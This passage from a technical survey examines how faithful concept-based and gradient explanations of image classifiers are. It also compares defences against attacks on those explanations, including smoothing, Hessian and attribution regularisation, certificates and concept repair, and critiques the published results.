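Concept-based explanations can have large errors even without an attack. Kumar and Ahuja measured these errors with Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), a benchmark presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Its linear surrogate adds up the concept scores, weighted by their importance. The surrogate has no parameters to train, so it can't learn to compensate for a poor explanation.

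They first checked whether the measure itself works, using a ResNet-50 network that classifies photographs of objects. They started with a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the network's own last layer. Then they replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should report more error each time. These are the probability errors, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the maximum:

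| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| Measure from ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Measure from ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE and ConceptSHAP, two earlier concept-based methods, each have their own measure of faithfulness. The ICE measure ignores the importances, so it can't detect that they are random. The ConceptSHAP measure trains a small network with about a million parameters to recover the model's activations from the concepts. Given random concepts, that network still recovered the right class for 97.6% of images, so a meaningless explanation scored as more faithful than a perfect one.

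SURF had an advantage in this test because the perfect explanation has exactly the same linear form as SURF's surrogate. The failures of the other measures are therefore more informative than SURF's success.

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on the same task, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the model | Rank correlation of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
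| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

ConceptSHAP and CRAFT had about the same probability error as the fully random explanation, and CDISCO did worse. Several methods recovered the model's top class almost every time, but so did the explanation with random importances (97.5%). There were also errors when the model estimated people's ages: the outputs rebuilt from the sparse autoencoder's explanations were off by 3.67 years on average, and those from CDISCO by 32.6 years.

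The problem arises partly because most of these methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. The concepts for "zebra" may then give a photograph of a truck a high zebra score. SURF counts this as an error, but someone who reads the zebra explanation only for zebras might not mind. SURF also covers only the final layer, so it doesn't measure how faithful the methods are at earlier layers.

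### What distance from the clean explanation can prove

Many attacks use the clean explanation as their reference, which makes sense only if that explanation was reasonably accurate. Let $T$ be the correct explanation of the original input, $T'$ the correct explanation of the attacked one, and $D$ the distance that the attack moved the reported explanation. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the error after the attack satisfies

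$$d\big(E(x'),T'\big)\;\ge\;D-d\big(E(x),T\big)-d(T,T').$$

The attack must therefore have increased the error if $D$ is greater than the sum of $d(T,T')$ and twice the original error. The objection is about $d(T,T')$, which measures how much the correct explanation itself changed. If the gradient counts as the correct explanation, $D$ equals $d(T,T')$ and the attack causes no error.

Comparing outputs removes most of this difficulty, because an attack that holds the model's probabilities fixed also holds the reference fixed. But the explanation had some error before the attack, so the distance alone proves that it became worse only if the attack moves the rebuilt probabilities by more than twice that error. For an image with the sparse autoencoder's average error of 0.195, the threshold is 0.39. For an image with CRAFT's average error of 0.878, it is 1.756, which no attack could reach because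 the distance can't exceed 1.

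## What makes explanations harder to attack?

Defenders can make an explanation more stable by smoothing it or by retraining the model. The fair test of either defence is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Testing a smoothed heatmap with an attack designed for the ordinary one shows little about how robust it is.

### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, which computes the explanation on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. The original network still makes the predictions. The attacker also replaces ReLU with softplus but raises $\beta$ towards 100 during the attack, while the defender keeps it at about 1.

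For example, in a single ReLU unit with input $z=w\cdot x$, the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $z=0$, so an attacker who moves $z$ from 0.05 to −0.05 removes the unit's whole contribution to the gradient map. Softplus has slope $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, so with $\beta=1$ the same move lowers the slope only from 0.51 to 0.49.

SmoothGrad keeps the original network and averages the maps of $N$ noisy copies of the image. The unit is active for some copies and inactive for others, so its average slope is the share of copies for which it is active. For a one-layer network $S(x)=\operatorname{relu}(w\cdot x)$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods agree exactly if the noise has the right distribution and $N$ is infinite:

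$$\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla S(x-u)\big]=\nabla S_{\beta/\lVert w\rVert}(x),\qquad p_\beta(u)=\frac{\beta}{(e^{\beta u/2}+e^{-\beta u/2})^2}.$$

Here $S_\beta$ is the network with softplus and $u$ is noise along the direction of $w$. The density $p_\beta$ is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of about $1.8/\beta$, so a small $\beta$ corresponds to strong noise. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, although β-smoothing and SmoothGrad produce similar-looking maps there. β-smoothing takes much less compute because it needs one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

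When an attacker had manipulated images to change the ordinary map, both methods restored the original explanation as the smoothing increased. In a more important test, Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 targeted attacks on the smoothed maps themselves. The resulting maps resembled the target less than in attacks on ordinary maps, even though the perturbations were about as large or larger. However, the attacks on most β-smoothed methods ran for at most 500 steps, compared with 1,500 for most of the unsmoothed ones, so longer attacks might have come closer to the target.

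β-smoothing also raises doubts about faithfulness, because it explains a different network from the one in use. At $\beta=1$, each softplus unit can differ from its ReLU counterpart by up to 0.69, and these differences build up over the layers. For DenseNet-121, the softplus maps had stopped resembling the ReLU maps at much higher values of $\beta$. A user should at least check that the softplus copy predicts the same class. SmoothGrad does use the deployed network, but it describes the network's average behaviour around the image, which can hide how it responds to the image itself.

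### Penalising curvature and large weights

Retraining avoids the problem of explaining a stand-in, because the model that users explain is also the one they deploy. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues add the size of the Hessian to the training loss $\mathcal L_0$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_0+\zeta\sum_x\lVert H(x)\rVert_F^2,\qquad \lVert H\rVert_F^2=\mathbb{E}_v\big[\lVert\nabla_x(v\cdot\nabla_x S)\rVert^2\big].$$

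The norm adds up the squares of all second derivatives. Computing it exactly would take one backward pass for each of the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image. The second formula estimates it from a random vector $v$ with two backward passes.

They also train with softplus and with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Both reduce an upper limit on the size of the Hessian. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. The last column shows the correlation between gradient maps before and after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range.

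| Activation | Weight decay | Hessian penalty $\zeta$ | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | none | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | none | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | none | 81.4% | 0.64 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | none | none | 85.6% | 0.34 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | none | $10^{-6}$ | 85.7% | 0.73 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | none | $10^{-5}$ | 85.6% | 0.84 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | none | $10^{-3}$ | 82.4% | 0.94 |
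| Softplus, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.01 | none | 72.0% | 0.89 |

The Hessian penalty offers the best trade-off, raising the correlation to 0.84 with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding weight decay of 0.0005 to a penalty of $10^{-6}$ left the correlation at 0.73, so combining the methods seems to help accuracy more than stability.

These tests used random noise, and an attacker could do much more damage. The penalty reduces the score's curvature at the training images, but the theoretical guarantee requires a small Hessian along the whole path from the original image to the attacked one. An attacker might find sharp curvature a short distance from a training image.

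### Penalising changes in the attributions

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the largest loss that an attacker can cause. This protects explanations only weakly, because changes in the attributions can cancel out. Suppose an attack changes two pixels, and one change raises the loss by 5 while the other lowers it by 5. The total loss stays the same, so adversarial training doesn't penalise the attack, even though the explanation has changed a great deal.

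In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen and colleagues prevent this cancellation. They use integrated gradients to divide the change in the loss $\ell$ between $x$ and $x'$ among the pixels, then add up the absolute values. Their two training objectives, which they call IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM, are

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{x'}\lVert\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\rVert_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(x')+\beta\,\lVert\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\rVert_1\big\}.$$

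In this formula, $\beta$ is a weight. Replacing the absolute values in IG-NORM with a plain sum and setting $\lambda=1$ turns the objective into ordinary adversarial training.

Chen and colleagues attacked the integrated gradients of each trained model. The table gives the share of the top features that stayed at the top, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | Flowers |
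|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% (99.2%) | 39% (90.9%) | 54% (98.6%) | 8% (86.8%) |
| Adversarial | 63% (98.4%) | 46% (85.7%) | 69% (97.6%) | 56% (83.8%) |
| IG-NORM | 71% (98.7%) | 59% (85.1%) | 75% (97.0%) | 65% (85.3%) |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 72% (98.3%) | 72% (85.4%) | 74% (95.7%) | 66% (82.4%) |

Both objectives did better than adversarial training on this score for every dataset and lost a similar amount of accuracy. On Kendall's correlation, however, IG-NORM did slightly worse than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and flowers (0.759 against 0.778).

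The training did not work as well as intended. When it stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues also found that training became very unstable in deeper networks, and they suspect the second derivatives the method requires are the cause.

### Making the gradient resemble the image

Singh and colleagues take a less direct approach. An attacked image is almost identical to the original, so if the gradient map always resembled its image, the map could not change much either. With $g(x)$ as the gradient of the correct class's score, they prove that

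$$\max_\delta\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert\;\le\;2\max_\delta\lVert g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\rVert+\epsilon.$$

Their method, attributional robustness training (ART), adds the following term to the usual classification loss, with both evaluated on a perturbed image:

$$\log\big(1+\exp\big(d(g_y,x)-d(g_j,x)\big)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, $g_y$ is the gradient for the correct class, and $g_j$ is the gradient for the highest-scoring wrong class. Training makes $g_y$ more similar to the image and $g_j$ less similar to it.

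The bound is loose. If we scale the map and the image to length one, two maps are at most 2 apart, so the bound is useful only when the cosine similarity between the gradient and the image exceeds about 0.5. The experiments therefore matter more than the proof. This table shows the top features of integrated gradients that stayed at the top after an attack, again with accuracy in brackets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Traffic signs | Flowers |
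|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% (95.3%) | 60% (95.7%) | 69% (99.4%) | 38% (93.9%) |
| Adversarial | 69% (87.3%) | 40% (92.8%) | 86% (98.4%) | 81% (92.6%) |
| ART | 93% (89.8%) | 61% (95.5%) | 92% (98.5%) | 80% (93.2%) |

ART's large advantage on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to every dataset. On house numbers it was hardly better than ordinary training, and on flowers it was slightly worse than adversarial training. It lost less accuracy than adversarial training on all four datasets, but it protected predictions less well. In a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, 71% of the top features survived with ART and 32% with adversarial training.

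Singh and colleagues also report that ART beats IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM, but they apparently copied the figures for those two methods, which match the ones Chen and colleagues published. Without any defense, Singh and colleagues' flower model kept 38% of its top features and Chen and colleagues' kept 8%, so much of ART's lead could come from using a different network.

The stable map is faithful in the narrow sense that it is the true gradient of the deployed model. But the training pushes gradients to resemble the picture, regardless of which features the model relies on. A map that outlines the bird may therefore be weaker evidence that the model uses the bird's shape than the same map from an ordinary model.

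### Preserving the direction of the map

*Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* introduces the integrated gradients regulariser (IGR). With $\tilde x$ as the attacked image, the objective is

$$\ell(\tilde x)+\lambda\big(1-\cos(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))\big).$$

The first term protects the prediction and the second keeps the map pointing in the same direction. For a network with one hidden layer and random weights, the paper shows that the cosine is approximately

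$$\frac{P(\text{unit active on both }x\text{ and }\tilde x)}{\sqrt{P(\text{active on }x)\,P(\text{active on }\tilde x)}}.$$

Raising the cosine therefore tends to make the same units active on both images. This fits the earlier explanation of why attacks work on ReLU networks, whose gradients change only when a unit switches on or off.

The paper also compares several defences under the same 200-step attack on integrated gradients. Besides those above, the comparison includes *FAR*'s training with Pearson's correlation, the curvature penalty from *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs on original and attacked images.

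| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32% | 43% | 47% |
| Adversarial | 34% | 32% | 72% |
| TRADES | 36% | 57% | 78% |
| Curvature penalty | 39% | 60% | 71% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 42% | 57% | 79% |
| ART | 30% | 32% | 70% |
| *FAR* | 52% | 74% | 72% |
| TRADES with IGR | 56% | 81% | 80% |

The CIFAR-10 column looks better than it should because two unrelated maps would share about 33% of their top features by chance (the attack uses the top 1,000, apparently out of 3,072 colour values). On the two greyscale datasets, they would share only 13%.

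TRADES with IGR did best on all three datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it was only two percentage points ahead of TRADES alone. Adding IGR slightly lowered the top-feature overlap in two of nine comparisons, including ordinary adversarial training on MNIST, although the paper states that IGR improved every method it was added to.

ART did worse than no defence on both greyscale datasets, and its score on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 70%. Differences in the networks and attack strength may explain much of this. A defence's score in the paper that introduced it is a poor predictor of how well it will do elsewhere.

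The effect of IGR on accuracy also varied. Adding it to TRADES on CIFAR-10 barely changed accuracy, from 81.3% to 81.7%. Adding it to ordinary adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 81.0%.

### Smoothing a model that already has a defence

Combining smoothing with retraining seems natural, but it may not help. Wang and Kong averaged CIFAR-10 maps over 300 noisy copies and attacked the averaged maps directly. For integrated gradients, the results were as follows:

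| Training | Top features kept, ordinary map | Top features kept, smoothed map | Kendall's $\tau$, ordinary map | Kendall's $\tau$, smoothed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 53% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| IG-NORM | 71% | 67% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| TRADES | 68% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| IGR | 84% | 85% | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Smoothing helped the undefended model but lowered both scores for IG-NORM and TRADES. Retraining made a much larger difference than smoothing. A defender who can retrain the model would gain little from also smoothing its maps, at least with this amount of noise.

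### How adaptive were these attacks?

The attacks on retrained models used the defended models' own gradients, so the attacker had the right weights. But an adaptive attacker would also choose an objective to suit the defence. This matters because a defence can seem to help under one objective and fail under another, as the gap attack showed. The comparison of IGR with other defences used only the top-$k$ objective, and it averaged the results of five attacks per image instead of keeping the most damaging one.

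A defence can also look strong because it makes the gradients useless to the attacker, which is called gradient masking. Singh and colleagues checked for this with an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. It left the model's accuracy at 44.7%, while PGD, a gradient-based attack, lowered it to 37.6%. If the gradients had been misleading, the gradient-free attack would probably have done better than PGD. This result is reassuring about attacks on predictions, but masking could still affect the second derivatives used to attack explanations. Running a gradient-free attack on the heatmaps would help test this.

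Two tests published in 2026 gave promising results, but neither is comparable with a 200-step attack on the map that users see. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour used only ten attack steps against models that they had stabilised with a higher learning rate. Kim, Han and Kwak attacked a simplified version of the Sharing Ratio Decomposition map.

### A certificate for smoothed maps

A certificate is a proven limit on what any attack can do, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Wang and Kong propose one for explanation maps averaged over noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$. It gives a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the smoothed maps before and after any perturbation with a Euclidean norm of at most $\epsilon$.

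The idea is that the noisy copies of the original image fill one ball, and those of the attacked image fill another. Where the balls overlap, both averages use the same maps, so only the rest can differ. Let $h(x)$ be the smoothed map, $M$ the largest possible size of an unsmoothed map, and $q$ the share of each ball that overlaps with the other. Their theorem is then equivalent to

$$\cos\big(h(x),h(x+\delta)\big)\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert h(x)\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h(x)\rVert^2+4M^2(1-q)^2}}.$$

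On MNIST with $\epsilon=0.5$ and $r=3.5$, this limit averages 0.51 for an undefended model and 0.64 for one trained with IGR. On ImageNet, it is 0.30 with the same settings and 0.20 with $\epsilon=2$. A cosine of 0.30 allows the map to turn by up to 72 degrees, which is a weak guarantee for such a small perturbation. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a perturbation of 0.5 changes each colour value by a third of one brightness level.

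The theorem fails even in a simple case. Take a model with one input and the output $f(x)=|x|$. Its gradient is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, so $M=1$. Let the original input be 1, the attacked input −1 and the smoothing radius 2. The noisy copies of the original range from −1 to 3, and their average gradient is 0.5. The copies of the attacked input range from −3 to 1, and their average gradient is −0.5. The two explanations point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. But the formula gives a lower limit of 0.45 for the cosine, because half of each range overlaps with the other.

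The formula wrongly treats a change at right angles to the original map as the worst case, but a change that also shortens the map can turn it further. If $a=2M(1-q)$ is the largest possible change, the correct limit is $\sqrt{1-a^2/\lVert h(x)\rVert^2}$ when $a$ is smaller than $\lVert h(x)\rVert$. When $a$ is larger, this argument gives no guarantee.

The correction matters a great deal for images. Since $\lVert h(x)\rVert$ can't exceed $M$, the corrected limit applies only if more than half of each ball overlaps, which requires a very large radius in high dimensions. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the radius must be at least about 10 for MNIST and 144 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Noise at either radius would change a typical pixel by more than a third of the brightness range. The largest radius that Wang and Kong tested was 3.5.

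They also checked the limit against 200,000 attacked MNIST images and found no violations. This is useful evidence, but it isn't a certificate, because it covers only the attacks they tried. Even a valid certificate of this kind would only guarantee that the map points in a similar direction, not that the most important pixels stay the same or that the map is faithful.

### Training concept scores to resist attack

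For concept bottleneck models, Sinha and colleagues adapt adversarial training to the concepts. Their method, robust concept learning, first perturbs each training image to make its predicted concepts as wrong as possible within a budget. It then trains the model on the combined loss

$$\gamma\,\ell_{\text{class}}(x)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{concepts}}(x)+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{concepts}}(\tilde x),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the perturbed image. The labels for $\tilde x$ are the original concepts, so the model learns to keep predicting a black wing despite the perturbation. Generating $\tilde x$ takes several additional gradient steps per image.

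The table compares models with and without this defence, using the same measures of erasure and introduction as before.

| Attack | Joint training | Joint, with defence | Hybrid training | Hybrid, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, digits | 67% | 22% | 51% | 18% |
| Erasure, birds | 66% | 32% | 59% | 23% |
| Erasure, knees | 62% | 5% | 54% | 1% |
| Introduction, digits | 114% | 18% | 102% | 13% |
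| Introduction, birds | 33% | 13% | 31% | 23% |

The defence made every attack less successful, but an attacker could still erase about a quarter of the targeted bird concepts from the hybrid model.

The knee results look almost too good. When the attacker tried to change as many concepts as possible, the average value changed by 0.70 with ordinary hybrid training and by only 0.0019 with the defence. The attack that ignored concepts still changed an undefended model's concepts by 0.21. A change as small as 0.0019 could mean that the defence works extremely well, that gradient masking stopped the attack, or that the model now gives nearly the same concept scores to every X-ray. A gradient-free attack and a check of how much the scores vary between patients would help distinguish these possibilities.

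This training can't be applied directly to post-hoc concept explanations, because it needs concept labels for the training images and it changes the model. An analyst using CAVs usually has to explain a model that someone else has already trained.

### Repairing concepts with logical rules

*Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* presents AGAIN, a method that corrects suspicious concepts while the model runs. It doesn't need attacked images for training, so it could in principle handle types of perturbation the developers never saw.

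The developers write down rules about which concepts and classes occur together and which exclude each other. Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and $\psi_i$ is 1 if the explanation satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Given the predicted class, the probability of a set of concepts is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\psi_i\Big).$$

If this probability is too far below its maximum, AGAIN flags the explanation as corrupted. It then tries switching concepts on or off to satisfy more of the rules, and feeds the corrected concepts back into the class predictor.

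For example, suppose one rule links zebras with stripes and has a weight of 1, and another excludes wings from zebras and has a weight of 0.8. If an attacker erases "stripes" from the explanation of a zebra, the satisfied weights add up to 0.8 instead of 1.8, so the probability is $e^{-1}=0.37$ times the maximum. With a threshold of 0.5, AGAIN would flag the explanation and switch "stripes" back on.

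An adaptive attacker would look for a false explanation that satisfies the rules. For example, if a species can have black or brown wings, changing one to the other breaks no rule. AGAIN also assumes that the attack leaves the predicted class unchanged. If the class is wrong too, the repair could make the concepts fit the wrong class and the error harder to notice.

The rules can also make a correct explanation wrong. An albino zebra has no visible stripes, but AGAIN might add them to the explanation. If the class determined every concept, all zebras would get the same explanation, which would contain no information about the individual photograph. The paper reports that AGAIN's explanations under attack are more comprehensible than those of several other concept bottleneck models. But it defines comprehensible as consistent with human insight and real-world logic, so a comprehensible explanation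 can still be wrong about the image.

### Protecting the example images

None of these methods was designed to protect the images that define a CAV. Retraining the model to resist small perturbations might help indirectly, because it should make it harder for token pushing to move an image's activations. Combining CAVs from several layers, as *GCAV* does, reduced the effect of the attack, but He and colleagues did not design an attack against the combined vector.

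An analyst could also collect two sets of example images from independent sources and compare the results, ideally the TCAV scores as well as the vectors. In the earlier worked example, the attack turned the CAV by only 37 degrees, from $(2,1)$ to $(0.5,1)$, which an analyst might put down to ordinary differences between the pictures. But it changed the TCAV score from 1 to 0. If the two sources give such different scores, at least one of them deserves a closer look.

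Once the analyst trusts a set of pictures, storing a cryptographic hash of each file makes later changes easy to detect. Comparing hashes won't detect perturbations that were already in the pictures when the analyst downloaded them.
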